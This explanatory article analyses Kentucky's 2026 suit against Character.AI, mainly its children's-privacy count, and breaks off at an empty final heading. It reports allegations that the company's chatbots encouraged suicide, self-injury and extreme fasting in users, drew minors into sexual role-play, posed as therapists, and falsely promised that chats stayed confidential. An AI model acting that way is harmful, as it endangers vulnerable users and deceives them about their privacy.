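# Kentucky's privacy-law claim against Character.AI over children's chatbot conversations

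## What is Kentucky's case against Character.AI?

*Commonwealth of Kentucky ex rel. Coleman v. Character Technologies* is a civil enforcement suit over Character.AI, an app in which people write or speak to chatbots that play characters. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the suit (No. 26-CI-00029) on 8 January 2026 in Franklin Circuit Court, a state trial court in Frankfort. Judge Phillip Shepherd presides. Coleman alleges that the app harmed children, that its makers misled the public about its safety, and that they used what children typed without their parents' permission. One of the five counts rests on the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act (the Data Protection Act), a privacy law that took effect one week before he filed the suit.

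The defendants are Character Technologies, Inc., a Delaware corporation with its main office in Menlo Park, California, and the two former Google engineers who founded it in 2021, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana. Shazeer is a former chief executive and De Freitas a former president. The state is suing both men alongside the company because, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), they personally wrote a substantial part of the product's code and directed the conduct at issue. Google is not a defendant. The "ex rel." in the title means that Coleman brings the case in the state's name. He sues to protect Kentuckians in general, and no individual child or parent is a party.

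Most of the complaint's 52 pages concern what the chatbots wrote to children. The state alleges that the chatbots encouraged suicide and self-injury, engaged minors in sexual role-play, and gave mental-health advice under titles such as "therapist" and "doctor". The complaint draws heavily on lawsuits by the families of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Juliana Peralta, aged 13, who both died by suicide after using the app. Coleman's office said Juliana died in 2025, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company over child safety*, a local television report. The complaint dates her death to November 2023; her parents sued in 2025.

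The state also argues that the founders knew the risks. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation that Google declined to release, allegedly over safety concerns. In the complaint, the state says the two men left Google to found their company after a public controversy in June 2022 over whether LaMDA was sentient, but elsewhere it inconsistently dates the founding to 2021. The state can still argue more narrowly that the founders knew of the controversy when they opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, three months later.

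Some of Kentucky's evidence came from Character.AI, which handed over internal documents under a confidentiality agreement before the suit. Parts of the public complaint, including excerpts from chats, are therefore blacked out. The state's claims are allegations, and the company disputes them. In a statement quoted in The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*, a spokesperson called the safety of users its "highest priority" and said the company was disappointed that Kentucky had sued after months of talks. The company later filed for bankruptcy, on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

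### How Character.AI works

Character.AI runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from vast amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. A short "definition" turns this model into a particular character. Anyone can make a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue, and other people can then talk to it. The company also makes characters, some in response to demand and market trends and others for holiday marketing. They range from historical figures and celebrities to characters from children's programmes; the complaint mentions *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

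When a user sends a message, the model predicts what that persona would say next, using the persona's definition and the chat history. The history matters for a privacy case because the product relies on a chat log, a stored record of what the user and chatbot said to each other, to let a character refer back to yesterday's conversation. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stores every exchange on its servers.

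Character.AI's website opened around 16 September 2022, and its phone apps followed in May 2023. Basic use is free. Subscribers to c.ai+ pay $9.99 a month for characters with more memory, control over the tone and length of replies, and the ability to skip the waiting room at busy times. Since June 2024, users have also been able to talk to characters in audio calls.

The complaint says Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly active users, citing a statistics website. It also cites a press report of more than 100 million characters and 2 billion minutes of chat a month. Better figures for American children emerged later, when a coalition of states filed a notice in the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that cited Kentucky's complaint for figures from the company's own records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts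 by 13 March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of those, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. These figures include accounts no longer in use, and the under-18 count misses children who entered an adult's birthdate. For Kentucky alone, Coleman's office said only that there were tens of thousands of active users, thousands of them under 18, according to LEX 18.

Until late 2025, the app accepted a new user's birthdate without checking it. In October 2025, the company announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18, which took effect in November. Kentucky argues in its complaint that this is inadequate because a child can still get in with a false birthdate, and minors can still use Stories, a feature in which they set up a scenario and the chatbots act it out.

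### The five counts

A count is a separate legal claim, with its own legal basis. Kentucky brings five (KRS stands for the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the state's code of laws):

- **Count I:** unfair, false, misleading or deceptive business practices, under the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, KRS 367.110 and following.
- **Count II:** unfair collection and exploitation of children's data, under KRS 367.170, the central prohibition of that same Act.
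- **Count III:** processing of minors' personal data without verifiable parental consent or adequate disclosures, under the Data Protection Act, KRS 367.3611 and following.
- **Count IV:** violation of privacy protections, under KRS 365.732 and 365.734 and sections 1 and 10 of the Kentucky Constitution.
- **Count V:** unjust enrichment, under Kentucky common law, meaning that the defendants should give up profits they made unfairly.

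The claim under the new privacy law takes up four of the complaint's 151 paragraphs, numbers 136 to 139. Paragraph 136 repeats the earlier allegations by reference. Paragraph 137 describes the Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act treats personal data from known children under 13 as sensitive data, which gets stronger protection. In paragraph 138, the state alleges in one sentence that the defendants collect and process minors' personal data without verifiable parental consent or adequate disclosures, and that this "will violate" the Act once it takes effect. The future tense is odd, because the state filed the complaint a week after the Act took effect. In paragraph 139, the state asks the judge to declare that the conduct would break the law if it continued, and to order the defendants not to engage in it.

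Count III asks for no money, which the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* highlights. In the list of requests on the complaint's last two pages, the state asks for a declaration that the defendants wilfully broke the Consumer Protection Act, $2,000 for each wilful violation, and the surrender of their gains, but it does not mention the new Data Protection Act by name.

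### Two Kentucky statutes and a federal one

The Kentucky Consumer Protection Act is the state's general law against unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in any trade or commerce. It covers apps as well as used-car advertisements, and it does not depend on any definition of personal data. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a practice that violates the act and to impose civil penalties.

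The Data Protection Act is much newer and deals only with personal data. It began as House Bill 15 of 2024, the Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to consumer data privacy and making an appropriation therefor*, and much of its design follows Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021. It places duties on companies that hold personal data and gives Kentucky residents rights over their data, including the right to see it, correct it and have a company delete it. A parent can exercise these rights for a child. The two Kentucky laws are easy to confuse because both are in chapter 367 of the state code and their names differ by one word. Even the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, at the start of its summary, places the deception and data-exploitation claims under the new Act, although the state brings them under the old one.

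The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a federal law that requires online services to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from children under 13. Kentucky does not sue under COPPA, and its complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, but the state's Data Protection Act uses COPPA's definition of "child". A company that meets COPPA's rules on verifiable parental consent also automatically satisfies any duty to obtain parental consent under the Kentucky Act. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the company must first tell the parent what information it collects and how it will use and disclose it, and the parent must then authorise this.

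### Controllers, processing and personal data

Count III depends mainly on three definitions in the Kentucky General Assembly's text. Suppose an eleven-year-old in Louisville opens an account with her email address and tells a chatbot playing a kindly teacher that her parents are divorcing and she cannot sleep.

**Personal data** is any information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identified or identifiable person. The girl's message qualifies even without her name because it is stored in an account that can be linked to her. The definition excludes publicly available information and de-identified data, meaning data that nobody could reasonably link to a person or that person's device. Removing the email address might not de-identify the message if she had also named her school and street.

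**Processing** is any operation on personal data, and the Act lists collection, use, storage, disclosure, analysis, deletion and modification as examples. The company processes the girl's message when it saves it to the chat log, and again when the model uses it to generate the teacher's next line. If engineers later use the conversation for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected data, that is also processing, as is deleting the conversation. Storing messages counts even if the company never looks at them.

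The **controller** is the person or company that, alone or with others, determines "the purpose and means" of the processing. In the example, the company that runs the app is the controller because it decides whether to keep the girl's messages and what to use them for. A firm that merely stored the chat logs for that company would be a "processor", which the Act defines separately. The duties that Count III invokes fall on controllers.

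### In what sense the case was a first

Coleman's office announced that Kentucky was the first state to sue an AI chatbot company that had preyed on children and led them to self-harm, according to Howlett's *KY sues company that created Character.AI, chatbot blamed on 2 teenage suicides*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) also called the suit the first chatbot harm case by a state. Swift's *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US* (2026) attributed a broader claim to the state, that this was the first suit by any US regulator against a chatbot company. The narrower claim, that no state had previously sued a chatbot company over harm to children, is safer.

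Families sued Character.AI before Kentucky did. Sewell Setzer's mother filed her case in October 2024, and Kentucky's complaint cites several later cases by other parents. Unlike the families, Kentucky has public enforcement powers, so it can seek civil penalties and a statewide order without showing that a chatbot injured a particular child. Other states investigated the company, but in mid-October 2026 Coleman was still the only attorney general to have sued it, according to the states' notice that Bot Mutiny summarised, although Pennsylvania's medical board had taken action in May over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor.

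The suit was also the attorney general's first under the Data Protection Act, as Troutman Pepper Locke noted. Judge Shepherd therefore had no earlier enforcement suit by that office to consult on what the Act's terms mean, and the state does not explain in the four paragraphs of Count III how those terms apply to a chatbot.

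## What does the state say the company did with children's conversations?

Kentucky alleges that Character.AI drew private information out of children, starting with their birthdates. The state says the company stored and analysed this information and used it to improve a product that earned subscription fees. These allegations appear in the complaint's early argument that a Kentucky court has power over a California company, in its description of the app, and in short paragraphs across all five counts.

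### From sign-up to subscription revenue

Users open an account by typing a birthdate, which the Kentucky Attorney General alleges nobody checked until late 2025 (paragraph 62). The state also alleges that the company had no effective way to check identity or obtain a parent's consent, so nothing kept children under 13 from using the chatbots (paragraph 131).

She then starts talking to a character. The state alleges in paragraph 130 that the defendants modelled the chatbots to simulate "friendship, empathy, and trust", knowing this would attract and retain children, including some under 13. It alleges in paragraph 132 that Kentucky children shared their names, ages and preferences in long conversations and made "emotional or health-related disclosures". The girl's message about her parents' divorce and her sleepless nights would be one such disclosure.

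In paragraph 36, the state alleges that the company collects, stores and processes Kentucky residents' chat content, declared ages and session metrics (measurements of how people use the app) for "product analytics, personalization, and monetization". In paragraph 32, it alleges that the company tracks American users by age group and that the company's figures cover declared minors and children under 13. The state uses both paragraphs to show that the company does business in Kentucky, but they also contain the state's most specific description of what the company records.

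The state alleges in paragraph 133 that the defendants "collected, stored, analyzed, and monetized" children's conversations, including "behavioral cues" and emotional disclosures, to train the language model and generate subscription revenue. In paragraph 141, part of the count on older privacy protections, the state says the company handled children's chat logs and health-related statements without parental consent or "sufficient security controls", though it describes no leak or break-in.

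In the state's account, the company "monetized" conversations indirectly, by using them to improve its model and charging for the product built on it. The public complaint does not allege that the company sold the girl's messages to advertisers. Subscribers pay partly for a character that remembers more of what they have told it. The state also points to an agreement to license the company's model to Google and suggests that licensing could bring in more money later. If children's chats had shaped that model, the company could profit from them through a licence without sharing any messages.

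### The "private thoughts" passage

Near the top of its January report, The Record quoted the complaint's description of technology that leads users into "divulging their most private thoughts and emotions". The line comes from the state's argument that the product is unsafe, rather than from the core of its Data Protection Act claim. It appears in paragraph 52, which opens the factual allegations under a heading that calls the chatbots "defective by design". The lawyers argue there that the company rushed out an unsafe product to dominate a new market, and the same sentence also alleges manipulation and dangerous advice. Paragraph 52 does not mention consent or data collection. It is part of the Data Protection Act count only because paragraph 136 repeats every earlier allegation by reference.

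In its privacy case, the state argues that the design that makes a child attached to a character also produces the data. As evidence that the design creates attachment, it cites an April 2025 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, which described the chatbots as "designed to create emotional bonds". The state also quotes the company's help pages, one of which told users who wondered whether real people were watching their chats that characters were "good at pretending to be real". Shazeer predicted on a podcast in January 2023 that the product would help people who were "lonely or depressed".

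In paragraph 92, the state cites Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina, who told the television programme *60 Minutes* in December 2025 that AI's flattering design exploits children's vulnerabilities and uses their data to keep them engaged for as long as possible. This comes close to describing a feedback loop that the state does not spell out. Sympathetic replies encourage a lonely child to confide more, and what she says goes into the chat log. If the company trains its model on the conversations that held people's attention, the next version should be better at holding attention, and so at gathering more conversations.

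The complaint cites surveys that make the state's theory plausible, though they cover AI products in general rather than Character.AI specifically. In a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 38% of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. Common Sense Media found that 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental-health support.

Kentucky could win the design claim and lose the data claim, or the reverse, so its lawyers must prove each on its own facts. The chatbots could have manipulated the girl even if the company had deleted every message within a minute. The company would also have needed a legal basis for keeping what she typed, however dull and harmless the chatbots were. Joining the claims helps Kentucky's lawyers because the design explains why these chat logs contain more intimate material than, say, a shopping site's records.

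### What "participatory finetuning" means

In paragraph 122, part of the first count, the state accuses the defendants of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune its underlying LLM" (large language model). It calls this a form of unconsented "participatory finetuning", a phrase it puts in quotation marks but neither defines nor attributes to a source. It is clear enough from the context that the state means users' conversations become training material, so users help build the model without having agreed to.

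A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which its developers first set through general training. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. At each point in the text, a program compares the model's predicted word with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual word more likely. After many adjustments, the model writes more like the examples.

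Conversations from a companion app are useful training examples because they show how people respond to a character's replies, including whether they keep chatting or leave. Engineers can train the model on the conversations that lasted longest. They can also compare two possible replies to the same message and train the model to favour the one that users preferred. The state does not say which of these methods, if any, Character.AI used.

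Suppose the girl's talk with the kindly teacher runs for an hour. An automatic filter might select it for its length and add it to a training set with thousands of others, without anyone at the company reading it. Training would then adjust the model slightly, based on what kept her writing. The model would not store her message as a separate record, although language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. If the company later deleted her chat log, the adjustments to the model would remain.

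A character can refer back to the chat log during a conversation without changing the numbers that make up the model. Fine-tuning does change them, for every user, and the girl has no reason to expect that unless someone tells her.

Much of the accusation therefore depends on the word "retroactively." The state alleges that the company gathered conversations for one purpose and then used them for another. In paragraph 123, it also alleges that the defendants "failed to disclose" that they used children's data to improve the model and earn subscription revenue. It does not say when the purpose changed or which version of the model the company trained in this way.

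### What the public complaint supports and what it only asserts

A complaint begins a case, and the state does not have to prove its allegations at that stage. But this complaint documents some allegations far better than others. Most of its 97 footnotes cite news reports, company web pages and other lawsuits. None is attached to the main data allegations in paragraphs 32, 36, 122 to 123, 130 to 133, 138 and 141. Other parts of the complaint support some of these allegations, as the table shows.

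| Alleged step | Main paragraphs | Support in the public complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A child could sign up with any birthdate | 62, 131 | Press reports on false birthdates; the company's October 2025 announcement of age checks |
| Characters drew out private disclosures | 52, 130, 132 | A risk assessment, company marketing, and chats from two teenagers' cases |
| The company stored chats and measured use | 32, 36, 133, 141 | Indirect: replies draw on chat history, and the company reports usage to parents |
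| The company analysed children's emotional disclosures | 133 | None |
| The company trained its model on the chats | 122, 123, 133 | None |
| The training increased revenue | 133, 148 | The subscription price, but no revenue figures |

Messages reproduced in the complaint leave little doubt that children tell the chatbots very sensitive things, but they do not quite fit the claim under the Data Protection Act. In these messages, Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta told characters about suicidal thoughts. According to *60 Minutes*, Juliana mentioned her suicidal intention 55 times. But both were teenagers, and their families sued in Florida and Colorado. The public complaint contains no conversation by a Kentucky child, or by any child whom the state identifies as under 13.

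The best public evidence that the company measured children's use is a safety feature called Parental Insights, introduced in March 2025. It tells a parent how long a teenager spends on the app each day, which characters the teenager talks to most, and how long they spend talking to each. The company could not have offered this without recording those details for minors' accounts. Parents do not see the conversations, which the state criticises as a safety failing. This also means that the company could hold a record of what a child confided that her parents could not read through the feature.

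The company's bankruptcy has since produced better evidence than the complaint did that it stored chats. The assets in the proposed sale include users' chat histories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that minors' chats are among them. The histories are also likely to be long. The US Trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcy cases, put average use at two hours a day, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

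The evidence on training is thinner. Jones (2026) writes in an opinion article, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, that the company is also offering its AI models and "training datasets" for sale. This shows that the company has training data, but not that the data includes children's chats. Writing ten months after Kentucky accused the company of training on users' conversations, Jones argues that the models may derive from data the company had no right to use, and that the bankruptcy judge should pause the sale until someone has established how the company built them.

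### The blacked-out passages and the October 2026 version

Kentucky filed a redacted complaint publicly and a complete version under seal. In an accompanying motion, its lawyers said they sealed the full version because it quoted or reproduced several documents covered by the state's confidentiality agreement with the company. They also cited KRS 367.250, a state statute that limits what the attorney general may disclose from a consumer-protection investigation. They took no position on whether the redacted passages should stay hidden, and reserved the right to challenge the redactions.

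The position of the redactions gives some idea of what they cover. Paragraph 33 is entirely redacted and follows the allegation that the company tracks users by age group. Most of paragraphs 64 to 66 is redacted, just after the passage on false birthdates. The lawyers also redacted extracts from chats in paragraphs 70 to 73 and the substance of three emails in paragraphs 108 to 110. They redacted nothing in the counts themselves, so the allegations about fine-tuning, concealment and missing parental consent read the same in the redacted and unredacted versions. Any further support for those allegations would have to come from the earlier redacted passages.

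Coleman filed the unredacted version publicly on 7 October 2026, five days before the company went into bankruptcy, and his office shared it with Reuters. The Reuters report, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), describes several chats that the state dates to 2025. In these, characters encouraged extreme fasting and self-injury in users who had said they were unhappy with their appearance or thinking of hurting themselves. Another user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had become hostile and urged the user towards suicide.

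Horwitz noted that the circumstances of the chats in the new material were unclear and that the state did not give every user's age, although it alleged that at least some were children. Another journalist tried to reproduce the behaviour on the app and could not (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The company had added safety measures before that test, so the result is weak evidence of what the chatbots wrote in 2025.

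Neither journalist discussed how the chats bear on the data claim. If the state blacked them out because they came from the company's confidential documents, as the motion suggests, the company had records of what those users wrote. A fragment of paragraph 72 that remained visible in January mentions "chat threads" that "were found between users and Character.AI chatbots", which suggests that somebody had searched stored conversations. This would support the allegation that the company stored conversations, but it would not show that engineers used them for training.

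Neither press report gives a number of minors, children under 13 or Kentucky users. A week later, the coalition of states took national account figures from Kentucky's complaint. Those figures probably come from paragraph 66, which is redacted in the public version after the opening words "As of March 2025". The only available figures for Kentucky are the round ones Coleman gave when he announced the suit.

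The emails are the most useful evidence of what the company knew. The public complaint already disclosed that a user wrote to the help centre on 14 March 2025 and received an automated reply promising to look into the report. It then described a complaint from "another minor" on 8 June, which implies that the state regards the March user as a minor too. The company had written warnings about specific conversations months before it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. The press accounts of these messages concern harmful replies, and do not show that managers knew of users under 13 or had approved training on children's chats.

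### What the company told users about their chats

Whether the company concealed its use of children's conversations depends heavily on its privacy policy at the time. In the public complaint, the state quotes the company's public promises about safety at length but nothing from the privacy policy, whether on chat content, training or children under 13. This leaves a gap in paragraphs 122 and 123. To prove concealment, the state's lawyers will have to compare what the company did with the data to what its policy disclosed when users wrote the messages. If the policy mentioned training, the company could answer that it had told users. That answer would be weaker for the girl in Louisville, because paragraphs 131 and 141 rest on the lack of parental consent, and an eleven-year-old cannot supply that consent by clicking past a policy.

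During the bankruptcy, the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous", according to Smalley, and read it as suggesting that the company could sell at least some users' chat histories. The company argues that the policy already permits it to transfer user data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (anoni.net community, 2026). Constantin reported that the attorneys general who oppose the sale maintain that the company promised users it would never sell their data. This dispute is about selling conversations, and a policy that is vague about sales could still be clear about training. But if government lawyers and the company cannot agree on what the policy allows, a child is unlikely to have understood it.

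Some of the chatbots themselves told users that their conversations were private. According to the US Trustee's filing, when a user asked about privacy, a chatbot replied that it would share nothing without "explicit permission" and called itself a "safe, confidential space". A character posing as a therapist told testers from two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to the states' bankruptcy notice, which Jones quotes.

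A language model writes such lines because a reassuring therapist would plausibly say them, whatever the company does with the chat log. A child cannot easily know this. The public version of Kentucky's complaint does not mention these assurances, although they would fit well with its theory that the product falsely promises secrecy just when a child is deciding how much to confide. They could also help the deception claim in the first count, because the state could show that the promise was misleading without proving that the company trained on a conversation. It would need to show only that the company kept the conversation and reserved the right to pass it on.

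The company's public replies have dealt mostly with safety. In January 2026, a spokesperson told The Record that the company was reviewing the allegations and had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for American users under 18. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not say whether the company had trained its model on children's conversations or asked any parent for permission. The company did not immediately respond when Reuters sought comment on the unredacted complaint in October.

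Ending open-ended chat reduces the number of new conversations that children add to Character.AI's records, at least where the company recognises them as children, but does not remove the old ones. In October 2026, nearly a year after the change, the company still held private conversations with children as well as adults, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It had collected users' accounts of their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles.

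## Does Kentucky's privacy law cover Character.AI and what its users type?

The Data Protection Act applies only to businesses that handle many people's data, so Count III could fail on that test before Judge Shepherd considers the children's messages. If Character.AI handles enough people's data, the state still has to show that the messages are personal data and that the company handled them after 1 January 2026.

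### Is the company large enough?

Under KRS 367.3613, the Act's *Application* section, a business must operate in Kentucky or aim its products at people there, and must control or process the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers during a calendar year. The threshold drops to 25,000 for a business that earns more than half its gross revenue from selling personal data. A "consumer" is a Kentucky resident acting as an individual rather than for a business or an employer, which includes children and people who use the app for free.

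Character.AI does business in Kentucky. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, it registered there in August 2023 and sells subscriptions to people in the state. Kentucky revoked the registration in October 2024 because the company had not filed an annual report, but people there could still use the app.

The 25,000-consumer threshold is unlikely to help the state, so it needs to meet the 100,000-consumer threshold. The law defines a sale as an exchange of personal data for money, and the public complaint does not allege that the company sold chats. The definition also excludes transferring data to a buyer in a bankruptcy, so the proposed sale of the company's assets would not count.

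WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety* reports that Coleman put the number of active Kentucky users in the "tens of thousands," though his office said the true number could be higher because the app does not verify ages. That figure seems to fall short of the Act's threshold, since "tens of thousands" normally means fewer than 100,000. But the Act counts everyone whose personal data the company controls or processes in a year, not just active users.

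The rough calculation below illustrates how close the number of active users might be. The complaint gives a figure of more than 20 million monthly active users, apparently worldwide. Kentucky has about 1.3% of the US population. The table uses two guesses at the American share of users and assumes that Kentuckians use the app as much as other Americans do.

| Assumed US share | US monthly users | Kentucky monthly users | At least 100,000? |
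|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 million | 65,000 | No |
| 50% | 10 million | 130,000 | Yes |

The Kentucky number passes 100,000 once Americans make up about 38% of users. The lower estimate, 65,000, would fit Coleman's "tens of thousands".

Monthly figures also understate the number of people who use the app over a year, because some leave and others join. If 65,000 Kentuckians used it each month, and a tenth of them were newcomers replacing people who had left, 6,500 new people would join in each of the eleven months after the first. That would make 136,500 different users over the year.

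Dormant accounts could raise the count a lot. Storing data counts as processing it, so a Kentuckian who opened an account in 2023 and soon stopped using it still counts in 2026 if the company has kept her email address and chats. Kentucky's 1.3% share of the 21.6 million US accounts in the states' bankruptcy notice would be about 281,000. Some people open several accounts, and the company may have deleted some accounts. But if it still had all of them, Kentucky's account holders would need to average 2.8 accounts each for there to be only 100,000 people. This estimate is better evidence than the monthly one because it starts from the company's own count of American accounts, and it suggests that the company probably meets the threshold.

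Visitors without accounts give the state weaker support. The state alleges that more than 180 million people visit the website each month, nine times the number of active users, although that figure may include repeat visits. Websites commonly record a visitor's internet address or save a small identifying file, called a cookie, on the visitor's device. Such records help the state only if the company can link them to an "identifiable" person, defined in the Act as someone who can be "readily identified directly or indirectly". An internet address alone may not be enough, but one that matches a logged-in user's would be. The definition of "consumer" is not limited to customers, so Kentucky parents, teachers and classmates whom users name in their chats might count too, though it would be hard to tell how many there are.

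The Act does not specify which calendar year matters, and Kentucky sued eight days into 2026. The total could be small if it includes only people who logged on during those eight days. But if storing users' data is enough, the company could have met the threshold on 1 January, because it already held the accounts.

Count III does not mention the threshold or give a number of Kentucky consumers in either version of the complaint. A Kentucky figure could be in one of the earlier passages that the state blacked out in January, such as paragraph 33. In paragraph 34, the state argues that the company's user databases cover the whole country and so "necessarily include" Kentuckians. That supports the court's power over the company, but it does not establish that the databases include 100,000 Kentuckians. The state could get the number of Kentucky accounts from the company, if its records show where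 users live.

The state also brings Count III against Shazeer and De Freitas. Google rehired both men in 2024, as Horwitz notes, more than a year before the Act took effect, so it is hard to see how either was still a controller of Character.AI's data in 2026. The counts under older laws avoid this problem because they can cover what the men did while they ran the company.

The Act exempts several kinds of organisation, including non-profits, universities, financial institutions and health businesses covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. Character Technologies is none of these. The Act also exempts health records that a health care provider keeps because of a professional relationship with someone. The company could in theory claim this exemption for chats with characters that call themselves therapists, but it would have to argue that the chatbots provide health care. In December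 2024, it announced that it would strengthen its warnings not to rely on them for professional advice.

### When is a chat log personal data?

The eleven-year-old's messages are personal data while they are in an account with her email address. It is less clear whether they are still personal data once the company copies them out of the account, for example to study how people use the app or to assemble training data.

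Engineers might replace her email address with the code "user 48213" and keep the list that matches codes to addresses in a separate, secure database. Her messages would then be **pseudonymous data**, meaning that nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information that the company stores separately and securely. Pseudonymous data is still personal data under the Act, and the company still needs consent to process any messages that are sensitive. But it does not have to honour requests to see, correct or delete the coded messages if it can show that it keeps the list separate and secure.

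The Act does not treat **de-identified data** as personal data. The messages would qualify only if no one could reasonably link them to the girl or her device, so destroying the list of codes might not be enough. The company would also have to take reasonable measures to stop anyone from making that link, commit publicly to not trying to make it, and bind anyone who receives the data by contract.

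Conversations are hard to de-identify because people identify themselves in what they write. A program can remove names and telephone numbers, but the girl may also have mentioned her school's mascot, her brother's broken arm and the month her father moved out. A neighbour could recognise the family from those details. The Act does not specify whether "reasonably" linkable covers links a neighbour could make, or only those the company or a stranger could make. A single line such as "I can't sleep" would be easy to de-identify if it were kept without a code or the surrounding conversation, but months of chat would be very hard to de-identify without removing most of what makes them useful.

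The Act also excludes publicly available information. If a user publishes a character she has written, or posts on the community feed the company introduced in August 2025, the company can reasonably treat that text as public. A private conversation with a chatbot is not available to the general public, even if she sends a screenshot of it to one friend.

It is less certain whether a model fine-tuned on the girl's messages contains personal data, because nobody can ordinarily trace the model's numbers to her. The state would have a stronger argument if someone could get the model to reproduce her words along with details that identify her. Kentucky's legislature did not address language models in the law's definitions, so a court would have to apply the general words "linked or reasonably linkable".

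### Which messages are sensitive?

All personal data that a company collects from a known child is sensitive, whatever the child writes. This is the only category of sensitive data that the state invokes in Count III. The other categories matter for teenagers, adults and children whose age the company does not know. A company needs consent before it processes sensitive data. It generally does not need consent to process other personal data, but it must still limit what it collects, keep the data secure and publish a privacy notice.

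**Precise location** counts as sensitive when technology such as satellite positioning locates a person to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres). The definition excludes the content of communications, so a street address that a user types into a chat is personal data but not precise location data.

**Genetic and biometric data** count as sensitive data when a company processes them to identify a specific person. Recording a user's voice during a Character.AI audio call therefore does not by itself produce sensitive data, but turning the recording into a voiceprint to recognise the speaker would. The same distinction applies to age assurance, meaning methods of estimating or checking a user's age beyond asking for a birthdate. Software that estimates age from a photograph without identifying the person would probably fall outside this category.

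The remaining category matters most for chat logs. It covers personal data "indicating" racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, a mental or physical health diagnosis, sexual orientation, or citizenship or immigration status. Some messages clearly qualify. A user who tells a character she is fasting for Ramadan indicates her religion, and one who asks for help with a visa renewal indicates his immigration status.

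Whether other messages count depends on how strictly a court reads "indicating", which the Act does not define. On a strict reading, a message must state the fact or make it plain, while on a broad reading, someone need only be able to reasonably infer it. The table below applies both readings to three invented messages from adults, so that the special rule for children does not affect the answer.

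| Message | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't see the point of getting up any more." | Not sensitive | Perhaps sensitive, if despair suggests depression |
| "My doctor says I'm bipolar, and the new pills make me shake." | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| "I take the captain's hand and tell him I love him." (a man, to a male pirate character) | Not sensitive | Perhaps sensitive, if the scene suggests that he is gay or bisexual |

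The word "diagnosis" is the main obstacle to treating the message of despair as health data. A diagnosis is a conclusion that someone has a particular condition, whereas a person may feel despair after a bereavement or a bad week. Lawmakers chose the broader word "health" when they defined profiling, the automated analysis of people's characteristics and behaviour, and could have used it here too if they had wanted to include everything a person says about their state of mind. On this reading, even a message about suicide, which is among the most private things people type, might not qualify as health data.

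The state could reply that a message can indicate a diagnosis without naming it. That argument is persuasive when a user describes months of symptoms, a prescription for antidepressants and weekly appointments with a psychiatrist, but much less so when a user writes one bleak sentence.

The chat log also includes the chatbot's replies, which can contain a diagnosis that the user never mentioned. If a character calling itself a psychologist tells a woman that she has an anxiety disorder, her account now contains that statement. The Act does not require a diagnosis to come from a doctor or to be correct. Horwitz quotes a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had called the user "just a kid who have mental illness". The quote alone doesn't show whether the user had mentioned an illness or the model had made it up. Either way, the statement could embarrass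 or harm the user if the company passed it on.

The pirate scene is weak evidence of the man's orientation because people on Character.AI write fiction. He may be playing a woman, or continuing the plot of a favourite film. Nor is a role-play sensitive just because it is explicit, since the category covers sexual orientation, not sexual behaviour. If the man stops the game to say that he is gay and has not told his family, that message is sensitive on either reading. Hundreds of romances with male characters and none with female ones would be stronger evidence than the pirate scene, but weaker than that message.

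A company with millions of users cannot settle such questions message by message. Someone who talks to characters for two hours a day, which the US Trustee gave as the average, will probably mention a religion, a diagnosis or a relationship eventually. The company would have to run software over everyone's private conversations to separate sensitive messages from the rest, and that analysis would itself be processing. It would be simpler to treat every chat log as sensitive and ask for consent at the start.

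Lawyers and officials also use "sensitive" in its broader everyday sense. The Illinois Attorney General applied the word to users' conversations about their emotional struggles, but only some of those conversations would meet Kentucky's definition. In paragraph 132 of the complaint, Kentucky alleges that children disclosed "personal and sensitive information", but that paragraph belongs to a count under the older Consumer Protection Act, where the new definition does not apply.

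### Do chats from before 2026 count?

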